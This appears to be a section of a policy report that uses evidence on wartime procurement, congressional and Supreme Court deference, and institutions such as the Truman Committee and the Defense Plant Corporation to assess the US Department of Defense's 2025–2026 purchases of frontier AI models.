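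Before 1940, patenting followed similar trends in the places that later received more and less funding from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Patenting rose with the contracts, fell when the war ended and then grew rapidly in the 1950s. A place where OSRD patents made up twice the share of local patents, say 10% instead of 5%, had about 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. By 1970 the most heavily funded places produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than places with no OSRD patents.

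Temporary orders from the state helped to create an industry that could grow without them. Gross and Sampat find that later federal research money was not necessary for the growth, and that OSRD's own contractors did not account for it. New companies formed, others moved in, and inventors benefited from having more colleagues nearby.

The main threat to the result is that OSRD did not choose its contractors at random. If officials picked fields that were about to boom anyway, the estimates would be too high. Gross and Sampat argue that military urgency drove the choices, and the parallel pre-war trends support them. Radar, for example, made up 6.6% of OSRD patents but only 0.2% of patents in the years before the war. Their estimates also measure the gap between places, which would widen even if one county had only attracted inventors from another. A separate comparison with Britain and France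 suggests that such moves do not explain the whole effect, because US patenting in the most heavily funded technologies rose over 50% more after the war than in those two countries.

State demand followed a different path from the industry it had helped to build. According to Gross and Sampat, government funding lay behind almost one in eight American patents at its wartime high. At the peak of the Cold War, the share was still a little over half that high, but it has since fallen to less than a fifth of it.

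### How Congress voted and spent

Howell, Jackman and Rogowski tested their theory of wartime deference with two kinds of record. For budgets, they compared the amounts presidents requested for federal agencies with the amounts Congress finally appropriated, and found that the two were closer in wartime. The test is useful because a president's request is public and specific. But presidents also know what Congress is likely to accept, and a president who asks for less than he wants will seem more successful than he is.

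They estimated legislators' positions from roll-call votes and looked for shifts as wars began and ended. They followed members who served in both war and peace, so that turnover would not be mistaken for members changing their positions. Members moved towards Franklin Roosevelt, a liberal, as the United States entered the Second World War, and towards George W. Bush, a conservative, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A general wartime shift towards conservatism would not explain both movements.

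The evidence for other wars is weaker or mixed, as the theory predicts, so the result depends heavily on two emergencies that both began with an attack on American soil. The bills that come to a vote also change in wartime, so a member may seem to have moved towards the president only because congressional leaders stopped holding votes on subjects where the two disagreed.

The budget result is more relevant to military AI because appropriations are Congress's most reliable means of control. But a larger appropriation can come with stricter conditions, which a measure of dollars alone would not show.

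### What war did to Supreme Court decisions

Lawyers have long assumed that courts defer to governments in wartime, mostly because of a few famous cases. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), for example, the Supreme Court upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from parts of the Pacific coast. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) examined whether people who claimed that the government had violated their rights were less likely to win during a crisis. They used all 3,344 cases on civil rights, liberties and criminal justice that the Court heard in its terms from 1941 to 2001.

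They used three definitions of a crisis. The narrowest covers five wars, from the Second World War to Afghanistan. A broader one adds events such as the Berlin Blockade and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a third covers periods when an international event raised the president's approval by at least 10 points. They dated each case by its oral argument, since the justices usually take their first vote within days of it. They counted a case as war-related only if it began during a war and arose from it. They judged this from the facts of the case, because justices may mention a war just to justify a ruling.

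The comparison has to allow for changes in the cases. If police search more aggressively during a war, the Court might strike down more searches even if it is just as willing to side with the police in any given situation. The facts of a case matter a lot in earlier research, where the predicted chance that the Court will uphold a search rises from 50% to 96% when the search is part of a lawful arrest. Epstein and colleagues therefore take account of each case's characteristics, the Court's political make-up and the lower court's decision.

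Epstein, Ho and colleagues found that during a crisis, Supreme Court justices were substantially more likely to rule against rights claims in cases unrelated to the war, but found no evidence of an effect in war cases. Their shorter account, *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, points out that nearly all supporters of the theory that courts defer to the government in wartime had expected the effect to be strongest in war cases.

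Their tentative explanation is that the justices approach war cases differently. They ask whether the president and Congress followed the proper procedure, for example whether Congress authorised what the president did, rather than weighing security against liberty. The outcome then depends less on how dangerous the times seem.

A simpler possible explanation is that the data contain too few war cases to show an effect. The Court heard only 62 war-related cases during a war and 72 in peacetime. If claimants win about half the time, the difference in success rates between those two groups has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, before any adjustment for differences between the cases. War could have cut the claimants' success rate by 10 points without the data showing it clearly. The margin is only about 4 points for cases unrelated to a war, so the finding about those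 cases is much firmer than the finding that the Court appears independent in war cases.

Justices also showed deference in a different set of cases, those between 1933 and 2007 in which the US government, a cabinet secretary or the president was a party. They were roughly 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars than in peacetime.

The effect may not last. Levey (2013) studied the Court's terms from 1994 to 2004 and found that the Court became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after September 2001, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. This supports Posner and Vermeule's expectation that deference rises and falls with the threat. The effect could still outlast the threat if later courts rely on precedents from those two terms. Epstein and colleagues suggest that judges give wartime precedents less weight in ordinary cases for this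 reason.

This evidence applies less directly to a company that challenges its exclusion from military contracts. Some of the war-related cases probably involved businesses, since they include military seizures of property and suits under wartime price controls. But the data as a whole are about rights and criminal justice, and they cover only the Supreme Court, while a supplier's case would start in a lower court.

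### Emergency constitutions in other countries

There is less research on countries outside the United States. *Conflict and Courts*, a study of civil war and judicial independence across democracies, notes that nobody had systematically examined how conflict changes judges' formal powers or their freedom from undue influence. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied the subject through the emergency provisions that about nine in ten constitutions contain. They compare how easily a government can declare an emergency and what extra powers it gains.

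Bjørnskov and Voigt then asked whether stronger emergency powers help governments protect people. After allowing for the severity of each natural disaster, they unexpectedly found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. Human rights also suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to gain power.

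The result counts against the claim that a less restricted executive handles an emergency better, but it is a correlation across countries that differ in many ways. A country with frequent crises or weak institutions might write broad emergency powers into its constitution and also have more deaths. Responding to floods and earthquakes doesn't require secrecy or an army, so the finding may not hold in war. A government can also get the powers it needs from ordinary statutes, as the United States does with the Defense Production Act, so a constitution is an incomplete guide to practice.

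### Few wars and one-sided samples

These studies can have thousands of observations and still provide little evidence about the effects of war itself, because they cover few wars. The Supreme Court data include 3,344 cases but only five wars. All the cases heard during the Vietnam War shared the same protests, crime rates and presidents, so they are not hundreds of independent tests of what war does. Better tests would require data on more wars, since adding cases from the same years would not help much.

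Ilzetzki's study and Gross and Sampat's avoid part of this problem by making comparisons within one war, but this means they can't estimate the war's total effect. Ilzetzki's method shows only why productivity rose more at some aircraft plants than at others. If every plant had become 20% more productive because of patriotism or a new alloy, the method would remove that gain along with everything else the plants had in common.

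Leaders are also more likely to start a war when they have money, popular support or a military advantage, and any of these could affect spending and oversight without a war. An attack from abroad is closer to a natural experiment, but the victim may have spent years rearming because it expected the attack. Most of the studies cover winning countries with working legislatures and good records. They provide little evidence about Russia or China, where courts and parliaments had much less independence to begin with.

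### Software companies with mostly civilian customers

The results for Congress and the courts do not depend on what the government is buying. If a conflict dominated national politics as the Second World War did, legislators would probably defer to the president on AI budgets as they did on other budgets. The industrial results are harder to apply to AI, because the government was the main customer for wartime aircraft, while AI companies also sell to offices, programmers and the general public.

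*Why Does GDP Move Before G?* (2022) examines how inventories in American industries changed after two events, the escalation in Vietnam in March 1965 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which it dates to January 1980. In simplified form, it models each industry's response as α + βθ, where θ measures how much the industry depends on government purchases. The group that includes aircraft, ships and missiles, for example, made 34% of its sales directly to the government, while wood products made none. The estimate of α was close to zero, so the two events had almost no effect on inventories in industries that did not supply the government.

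If the same relationship held for AI companies, one that made 2% of its sales to the government would respond about a seventeenth as strongly as the aircraft and shipbuilding group. Two events are weak evidence for such a rule, and software companies hold almost no inventories, so the response would have to appear elsewhere, such as in hiring or chip orders. Still, the reasoning suggests that the government's share of a company's sales is a better guide to the effect of war than the announced value of a contract.

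Learning by necessity could also apply to AI, since a company can run out of computing power just as an aircraft plant ran out of space. A large military order might push the company to run its models more efficiently. But civilian customers already create that pressure, so the order would add less than wartime orders did for manufacturers that had been making a few aircraft at a time.

Gross and Sampat doubt that their result would carry over directly, because today's research system is larger and more global and knowledge may move more easily. OSRD also funded subjects, such as radar, that few companies had been working on. Frontier AI already has large laboratories and private investors, so public money is more likely to change what they build for the military than whether the industry grows. Public money could still matter a great deal in areas with few civilian buyers, such as models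 for classified networks.

A large civilian market also gives the state more capacity to draw on. *Engines of Power* (2021), which compares AI with the spread of electricity, describes how armies came to rely on civilian companies that could mass-produce standardised weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Those factories took years to build up, whereas a model that already serves civilian customers can be available to a ministry much sooner. A government in a hurry therefore has less reason to finance a new industry and more reason to take capacity from existing customers, by paying more or by legal order.

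## Case histories of twentieth-century war economies

During both world wars, the British and American governments took capacity from civilian industry and paid for new factories. They had to decide who got scarce materials, who bore the risk of building a plant and how much profit a supplier could keep. Legislators watched some of these decisions closely but knew almost nothing about others.

### Shells, steel and profits in the First World War

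Britain ran short of artillery shells in the spring of 1915 because the War Office relied on a small group of arms firms that could not fill its orders. David Lloyd George took charge of a new Ministry of Munitions, which gave work to engineering companies of all kinds and built or took over more than 200 factories. The Munitions of War Act of 1915 let the ministry declare a private works a controlled establishment, whose owner could keep profits only up to a fifth above the pre-war average. Workers could not strike, and anyone who left without a certificate had to wait six weeks before another munitions employer could hire them.

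Accountants at Britain's Ministry of Munitions could inspect a contractor's books and compare its costs with those of state factories. Lloyd George told the House of Commons in August 1919 that the price of an 18-pounder shell had fallen from 22s 6d to 12s, and that this kind of checking had saved £440 million in all. But he had founded the ministry and so had an interest in crediting it, and shells would have become cheaper anyway as factories gained experience. Parliament's committee on war spending did not start work until 1917.

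The American War Industries Board, created in July 1917, had less legal power. Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street speculator who became its chairman in March 1918, ranked orders by urgency, so that a factory had to fill a Navy order before a piano maker's. The board relied largely on the powers of other agencies, which could deny coal or railway wagons to a company that refused to cooperate. The government mostly bargained over prices, and in September 1917 steelmakers agreed to sell plates for 3.25 cents a pound, down from a market price of about 11 cents. Efficient mills still made large profits, because the price had to be high enough to keep the inefficient ones working.

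Both governments paid for the war mainly by borrowing. The US Treasury sold about $21 billion of Liberty and Victory bonds to the public, while taxes covered less than a third of the cost. They also taxed profits above a normal level. Britain's excess profits duty started at 50% in 1915 and reached 80% in 1917. A company that normally made £100,000 but made £300,000 in 1917 owed the state £160,000 of the extra £200,000. But the tax gave the company little reason to control its costs, because the state would take 80% of anything it saved.

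Congress held 116 investigations into how the administration had run the First World War, all of them after it ended, according to High (1943) in *Reader's Digest*. The best known, under Senator Gerald Nye of North Dakota, began in 1934, too late to change any wartime contract. Nye's committee questioned about 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family, about arms sales, profits and war loans. It documented bribery in foreign arms sales and very high wartime profits, but did not prove that bankers and arms makers had pushed the country into the war. In 1936 the Senate stopped funding the inquiry after Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of misleading it about the Allies' secret treaties. By then the hearings had helped win support for laws that restricted arms sales to countries at war.

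### Allocating materials in the Second World War

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, officials again ranked orders by urgency. The armed services soon gave top ratings to more orders than the country had metal to fill. If ten buyers had first-priority certificates for steel and a mill had enough for six, the mill couldn't use the certificates to decide which four to turn away.

In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive. The board stopped the production of civilian cars within weeks, and in 1943 it introduced the Controlled Materials Plan. Under the plan, the Army, the Navy and other major users estimated each quarter how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each user a quota. The users divided their quotas among their contractors,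 who passed shares on to subcontractors. If the Navy asked for 3 million tons of steel and got 2.4 million, the Navy, not the board, decided which ships to delay.

The board's economists also checked the military's plans. In 1942 Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan calculated that the services wanted more in 1943 than the economy could produce. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, dismissed their work at first. That autumn the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme from about $93 billion to $80 billion. Kuznets and Nathan worked outside the services and had better production statistics than they did.

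### How the Defense Plant Corporation financed factories

In the summer of 1940, officials assumed that private capital would pay for new munitions plants, according to the War Production Board's *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities, May 1940 to June 1942* (1944). But many companies remembered the idle factories of the 1920s, and a bomber plant might be worthless after the war. The government let companies write off the cost of a new plant against tax over five years, but this helped only companies willing to put up the money.

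The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body set up in August 1940, took over the financial risk of building plants. The armed services and production agencies told it what they needed, and it had the plants built, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?* The corporation paid for each plant and kept the title, while a company usually ran it.

One of the largest was Willow Run, near Detroit, where Ford made B-24 bombers. The corporation paid very roughly $100 million for the factory and its machinery and leased them to Ford. This let Ford make bombers without risking its own capital, and the government did not have to run an assembly line. Rent on such leases was often nominal, because the Army was buying the output and any rent would have been added to the price it paid. Production started so slowly that people called the plant "Will It Run", but by 1944 it could finish about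 one bomber an hour.

Ford did not want to buy the factory after the war. The government leased it to a new car company, Kaiser-Frazer, which bought it in 1948 for about $15 million, a small part of its cost. General Motors acquired it in 1953. The government also built a steelworks at Geneva, Utah, for about $200 million and sold it to U.S. Steel in 1946 for $47.5 million. The prices were low, and few buyers needed factories that large, but the plants had already done the job the government built them for.

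The corporation owned about 1,000 plants that had cost $6.8 billion, according to TIME's *For Sale*. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* quotes one of its former executives, John Snyder, who recalled a total of over $11 billion. The lower figure is probably closer to the cost of what the corporation built, since Snyder was looking back and may have counted money for other projects. Federal money paid for nearly all the new aluminium and magnesium capacity and all the new synthetic rubber capacity.

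Selling the plants also gave the government a chance to reshape industries. It sold aluminium plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, which ended Alcoa's near-monopoly. The Senate's Truman Committee had warned in *Outlines of Problems of Conversion from War Production* (1943) that waste included building plants with no use after the war, as well as overpaying.

### Costs, profits and research contracts

The government often used cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contracts because nobody knew in advance what a new bomber or a camp in a swamp would cost. It paid the contractor's allowable costs plus a profit agreed at the start. According to the Navy Department Library, these contracts made up almost three-quarters of the value of the Navy's wartime construction contracts. Contractors earned no extra profit by wasting money, but the fixed fee did not penalise them for it. If a job had an estimated cost of $10 million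 and a fee of $500,000, the fee stayed at $500,000 when the cost rose to $15 million. Some contracts in the First World War had paid a percentage of cost instead, and at 5% the same overrun would have raised the fee to $750,000.

The Renegotiation Act of April 1942 let officials reopen prices after seeing how much a company had made. A company with more than $100,000 a year in war sales, a threshold that Congress later raised, had to submit its accounts. Officials then decided how much of its total profit on war work was excessive, considering its efficiency, its risks and how much public capital it had used.

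Under renegotiation, a company that made $8 million in profit when officials judged $4 million to be reasonable had to return the other $4 million. But if the company would have paid 80% of that money in tax anyway, the government gained only $800,000. Renegotiation recovered more than $10 billion before subtracting the tax that companies would have paid, and far less after. It was also hard to tell a company that had overcharged from one that had become more efficient, because both had high profits.

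Nobody can promise to deliver an invention by a certain date, so the Office of Scientific Research and Development contracted with universities and companies to investigate a problem, such as how to make a radar set small enough for an aircraft, and report the results. It repaid salaries, materials and an allowance for overheads, and its policy was that contractors should neither gain nor lose money. Many contractors could keep their patents as long as the government got a free licence. The state therefore paid for a great deal of research without owning the laboratories or always owning the results. Gross and Sampat found that patenting stayed higher for decades where this money went, which suggests that the arrangement did not hold back later civilian work.

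### The Truman Committee

The Senate created its Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program on 1 March 1941, nine months before the United States entered the war. Congress had approved $10.5 billion for defence, and Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, had driven 10,000 miles to see how contractors were spending it. The resolution gave the committee authority to investigate the buying and building of supplies, munitions, vehicles, aircraft, ships, plants and camps, according to the Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII*. Truman stayed out of strategy because he had read the hearings of a Civil War committee that constantly second-guessed President Lincoln and his generals, and he did not want to do the same.

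The Senate initially gave the Truman Committee $15,000. Congressional leaders assured Roosevelt that it could not cause much trouble with so little money, according to *The Truman Committee*. More than half went to the salary of the chief counsel, Hugh Fulton, so government agencies officially employed some of the staff. The Housing Administration, for example, paid Walter Hehmeyer, who handled the committee's press. In *Walter Hehmeyer Oral History Interview* (Fuchs, 1972), he said this was legal but undesirable, because the committee might have had to investigate those agencies. The Senate later provided more money. By 1943 the committee had spent about $200,000 and had 15 investigators and 18 clerks and stenographers, according to High.

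Truman asked radio listeners to report waste, and thousands wrote in. Investigators followed up the letters, but most cases never reached a public hearing, because Truman preferred to give the facts to the department responsible and let it correct the fault quietly. The War and Navy Departments each assigned an official to the committee full-time to speed this up. The committee could summon witnesses and publish what it found, but it could not order a change or punish anyone. In seven years it held 432 public hearings and 300 closed ones and issued 51 reports, all unanimous. Unanimity made the reports hard to dismiss as partisan, but it may also have kept the committee away from divisive subjects. Critics accused the committee of avoiding the issue of racial discrimination by military contractors.

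The committee did not try to judge technical questions itself. When an inventor named Tony Gazda complained that the Navy would not test his improved anti-aircraft gun, the committee insisted on a fair test. Truman sent Hehmeyer to the proving ground with a general who outranked everyone there. The gun malfunctioned during the anti-aircraft firing. The Army later gave Gazda a development contract, but the war ended before the gun went into production. A legislature with no AI specialists could likewise insist that a department test a model properly.

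The committee's first full investigation covered the camps the Army was building for its new recruits. The senators visited nine and found that cost overruns were normal, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. In Florida, a contractor doubled its profit by breaking the terms of its agreement. At Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, the contract called for 17 miles of railway to bring in building supplies, but nobody could have finished the line in time, so trucks brought everything. TIME reported the committee's conclusion that the Army lacked adequate plans and had wasted at least $100 million of the $828 million it spent on 229 troop-housing projects. The Army then changed how it awarded contracts, and the committee recommended that the Corps of Engineers manage such projects.

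The most specific claim about the committee's savings also comes from this investigation. General Somervell credited it with saving $250 million on camp construction. High put the total at $1 billion or more by 1943 but gave no calculation for the rest. The best-known figure, $15 billion, was Truman's own estimate, according to HistoryNet. The Levin Center says people believe the committee saved $10 billion to $15 billion, citing the HistoryNet article. *A New "Truman" Committee* (2006), a political document calling for a similar inquiry, repeated the $15 billion figure.

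None of these figures is a sound estimate, because none shows what the contracts would have cost without the committee. They could even be too low, since some officials and companies corrected abuses just to avoid an investigation. The committee cost less than $1 million over seven years, so even a tenth of the savings Somervell claimed would have been 25 times its cost.

Safety was a larger concern in the investigation of Wright Aeronautical, the Curtiss-Wright subsidiary that delivered defective aircraft engines. An Army inspector testified that when he complained about rough bearings, he was told that in wartime "we couldn't be too choosey". Workers took apart three engines that were ready to ship and found none fit to install in an aircraft. Managers deliberately misplaced paperwork that identified bad parts. Some Army officials regarded writing to Congress about such problems as insubordination,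 but the committee could act on complaints that the Army's own chain of command had ignored.

Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wanted to disband the committee after Pearl Harbor because he feared it would interfere with the war effort. Truman took the matter to Roosevelt, who backed the committee. It was less successful against the "dollar-a-year men", executives who worked in the war agencies for a token salary while most of them stayed on their companies' payrolls. By 1942 there were almost a thousand. The committee said they were in effect lobbyists, but the practice continued throughout the war. Governments that bring in AI executives as advisers face the same conflict of interest.

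### Paying for the atomic bomb in secret

The same Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, though most of its members did not know what they were paying for. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the director of the wartime research office, asked Roosevelt to include at least $315 million for the project in his requests to Congress (Bush 1942, *Present Status and Future Program*). Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants that month. The total eventually passed $2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

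The Manhattan Project first drew on funds that Congress had approved for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production", a vague heading that sounded like faster munitions output. By 1944 these funds were not enough, so officials went to congressional leaders, who agreed to put $800 million under the same heading. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. She read the floor debates on the bill and found no real discussion of the item.

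Truman came close to discovering the Manhattan Project. In June 1943 his committee started asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building the Hanford plutonium plant. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave the site out of his investigations. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*. He did not learn what Hanford was for until he became president in April 1945.

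By early 1945 it was difficult to keep the rest of Congress away from the project. That February, Patterson (1945) told Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that it employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion, and that members who could find out nothing officially were growing impatient. Patterson declined to answer several of a House subcommittee's questions about the project in a closed session. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who made his own inspections of military sites, threatened to demand an investigation.

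Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which might answer rumours of extravagance without revealing the project's purpose. He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to visit the main sites. Engel eventually went to Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, with a small group.

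The secrecy gave Congress a limited check on the bomb's cost but almost none on the decision to build it or on how to use it. The few leaders who knew about the project had agreed to keep it quiet before they could consult colleagues or independent experts. Congress learned much more about army camps than about the bomb because of this secrecy, which the president and the War Department controlled. Neither the war nor the amounts involved explain the difference, since the same department ran both at the same time and the bomb cost more than the camps.

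### Cold War orders and the first integrated circuits

American defence spending fell quickly after 1945, then more than tripled during the Korean War. It stayed at around three times its 1950 level after the armistice because the government was now arming against the Soviet Union. From the 1950s the armed forces ordered successive generations of missiles, aircraft and electronics, and some companies kept factories and engineers mainly for that work. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, and it remains in force.

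Some oversight also became permanent. A Renegotiation Board reviewed defence profits from 1951 to 1979. From 1962 the law required companies to disclose accurate cost data when they negotiated large contracts. In 1965 DoD brought its contract auditors together in one agency.

Standing military demand also helped start the market for integrated circuits, or chips, which combine many transistors on one piece of material. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed them in 1958 and 1959, but they were too expensive for most civilian products. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force then chose them for the Minuteman II missile. These two decisions moved chips into large-scale production, according to a researcher quoted in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). The table's figures come from History of Computer Communications'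 *The Integrated Circuit*, which takes them from the economist Richard Nelson.

| Year | Sales to the US government ($ million) | Sales to other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government bought more chips every year, but its share fell because civilian sales grew faster, from $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. Large orders let manufacturers lower their costs, and the missile and spacecraft programmes gave other buyers evidence that chips were reliable. John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry puts the average price of a chip at $50 in 1962 and a little over $2 in 1968.

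It is less clear which programme mattered most. FedTech reports that NASA was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s, while the Computer History Museum says that Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer by 1965. The two claims cannot both be true of 1965. The whole government bought 72% of the chips that year, so a 60% share for NASA would have left at most 12% for Minuteman. The 60% figure probably belongs to an earlier year.

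Computer makers would probably have adopted chips eventually without these orders, because the cost of wiring separate transistors together was rising, but the government made it happen sooner. The government had the most influence over chip design during the roughly four years when it was almost the only customer.

### What ended after each war

| War | What ended | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | The War Industries Board closed around the start of 1919 and the Ministry of Munitions in 1921. Both countries then dropped their excess-profits taxes | Larger public debts, and experience with priorities and price controls that officials used again in the next war |
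| Second World War | The War Production Board and the Defense Plant Corporation closed in 1945 and the wartime research office in 1947. Most American price controls ended in 1946 | The nuclear weapons plants, some government-owned ammunition factories, tax withholding from wages and a permanent Senate investigations subcommittee |
| Korean War | Price and wage controls ended in 1953 | High defence spending, the Defense Production Act and, until 1979, the review of defence profits |

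Governments closed most of the agencies that directed civilian industry within about three years of the end of each war. The US government had surplus property that had cost about $51 billion, according to the U.S. Congress, and sold much of it cheaply. It was more likely to keep things that still had a military use or that raised revenue. The record therefore only partly supports Higgs's ratchet theory. Most of the controls ended, but the next government that wanted them could draw on existing laws and experienced people.

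The Truman Committee's successor shows that a permanent investigative power can pass to people who use it with less restraint than those who first held it. In 1948 the Senate gave the committee's work to what became the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Joseph McCarthy became the subcommittee's chairman in 1953 and used it to pursue suspected communists.

### How well the state managed production

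When its munitions production peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, the United States was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies combined, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. Historians disagree about how much credit the government deserves. Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that the government's role was much larger than most Americans remember. The government paid for most of the new munitions plants, military officials bargained hard over prices, and the president sometimes seized companies that would not cooperate. In Wilson's account, business groups shaped postwar opinion with a long publicity campaign that credited free enterprise.

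Higgs doubts that the wartime boom made people better off. The government set many prices, so the output figures don't show what buyers would freely have paid for the goods. Unemployment fell partly because the armed forces took more than ten million people. Civilians could not buy new cars. This is a strong argument against treating the war as a model of prosperity, but it is less relevant to whether the government got the weapons it wanted.

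In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2023) challenges the belief that war production made American industry more efficient. He finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, and by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948. It was therefore almost a fifth below its 1941 level at the end of the war and still about 9% below it in 1948.

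In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, Field attributes the decline in American manufacturing productivity partly to manufacturers having to switch to unfamiliar products and partly to enemy action cutting off supplies such as natural rubber. The yearly wartime figures are uncertain because wartime factory output is hard to value. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is safer because both were peacetime years for most of American industry. *Economics of the Second World War*, an introduction to a set of articles on Field's work, suggests that the American decline was probably not unusual among war economies.

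Field's results are compatible with Ilzetzki's finding that aircraft plants became more productive when they received more orders. Suppose a factory makes $100 worth of cars per hour of work and switches to bombers. Its output is only $60 per hour at first, but rises to $80 with practice. A study that covered only bomber production would find a gain of a third, while one that also covered car production would find a loss of a fifth.

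Wilson has the better evidence on who paid for and directed war production, while Field's evidence is better on how that production affected efficiency. Together, they suggest that a government can get enormous quantities of what it orders without making industry as a whole more productive.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Defense Plant Corporation existed because private investors would not pay for factories that had only a wartime use, whereas AI companies can raise money for data centres that civilian customers will use. The early chip market is also a poor guide to AI, because the government was almost the only buyer of chips in 1962.

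Allocation would also work differently. A ton of steel used in a tank cannot be used in a ship, but the Army and the Navy can use copies of the same AI model. They would compete for the chips and electricity needed to run it. A modern version of the Controlled Materials Plan would therefore have to ration computing capacity.

Reviewing profits would be harder than it was in the 1940s. A bomber plant made bombers for the government, so most of its costs clearly belonged to the contract. All of an AI model's customers share the cost of training it. If training costs $1 billion and the government accounts for 2% of use, an accountant could charge the government $20 million for training, or charge only the cost of running the model on the grounds that the company would have trained it anyway. The choice would greatly change the supplier's calculated profit on the contract.

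Truman's investigators could see lumber rotting in the snow and have someone take an engine apart, but a fault in an AI model may appear only in certain situations, and the people who see it may not recognise it. However, the committee's best leads came from employees who knew their company or agency was hiding something, and such people work at AI companies and in defence departments too.

The Manhattan Project is often the first comparison people make with a secret government AI programme. In 1944 hardly anyone outside the project knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and the government controlled all of it. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, sell their models to the public, so legislators can learn roughly what the technology can do. A government can still hide which models its forces use, for what purpose and with what results.

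## What budgets and contracts show about present demand

Governments that keep their use of AI secret still have to request money and sign contracts, and some of those records become public. US records show that the Department of Defense has sought frontier models much more urgently since 2025. But the department has publicly committed very little money to the models themselves, and most of the large figures in the news are requests that Congress has not granted.

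### The agreements of 2025

The US Department of Defense signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office capped each agreement at $200 million (CDAO 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic workflows", in which software carries out a series of tasks with little supervision.

The legal commitments to pay, called obligations, were far smaller. DoD obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov, a commercial tracker of federal contracts, lists the same figure for Anthropic, and EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reports it for Google. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the OpenAI deal, which was due to finish in July 2026, with Pentagon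 technology contracts that spread a large headline sum over many years. But at the end of March 2026, HigherGov still listed only $2.0 million in obligations to OpenAI, and DoD had extended the work to June 2027.

The real total could be much higher, since a commercial tracker can miss later or classified orders. Jack Poulson, a journalist who reported on a separate $3.5 million deal between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, notes that "other transaction" agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that even basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting are often hidden from Congress and the public.

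More is known about what the companies agreed to do. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained by suing the government. All four companies agreed to advise DoD on its AI strategy, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, DoD could brief them on missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. DoD later added products and services to the agreements but blacked out the descriptions.

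This makes it harder to separate state demand from supply, because the sellers are helping the buyer decide what it needs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. DoD needs advice from the people who build the models, but it also needs someone who isn't selling a product to check that advice.

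### From four suppliers to eight

In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and set up seven projects, including one on drone swarms and one on AI agents for planning and managing battles. The memorandum is good evidence of what DoD's leaders wanted, but it provided no funding.

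In December 2025, DoD launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. Over 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), which cites the department. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон* later gave DoD's figure as 1.7 million of its 3 million staff. Both figures count everyone who has used the site at least once, so they don't measure how much each person uses it.

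On 1 May 2026 DoD announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks, and the list soon reached eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of them mainly sell chips or cloud computing rather than frontier models. DefenseScoop (2026) linked the announcement to the 2025 contracts and GenAI.mil. The agreements do not show how much the department will buy from each company.

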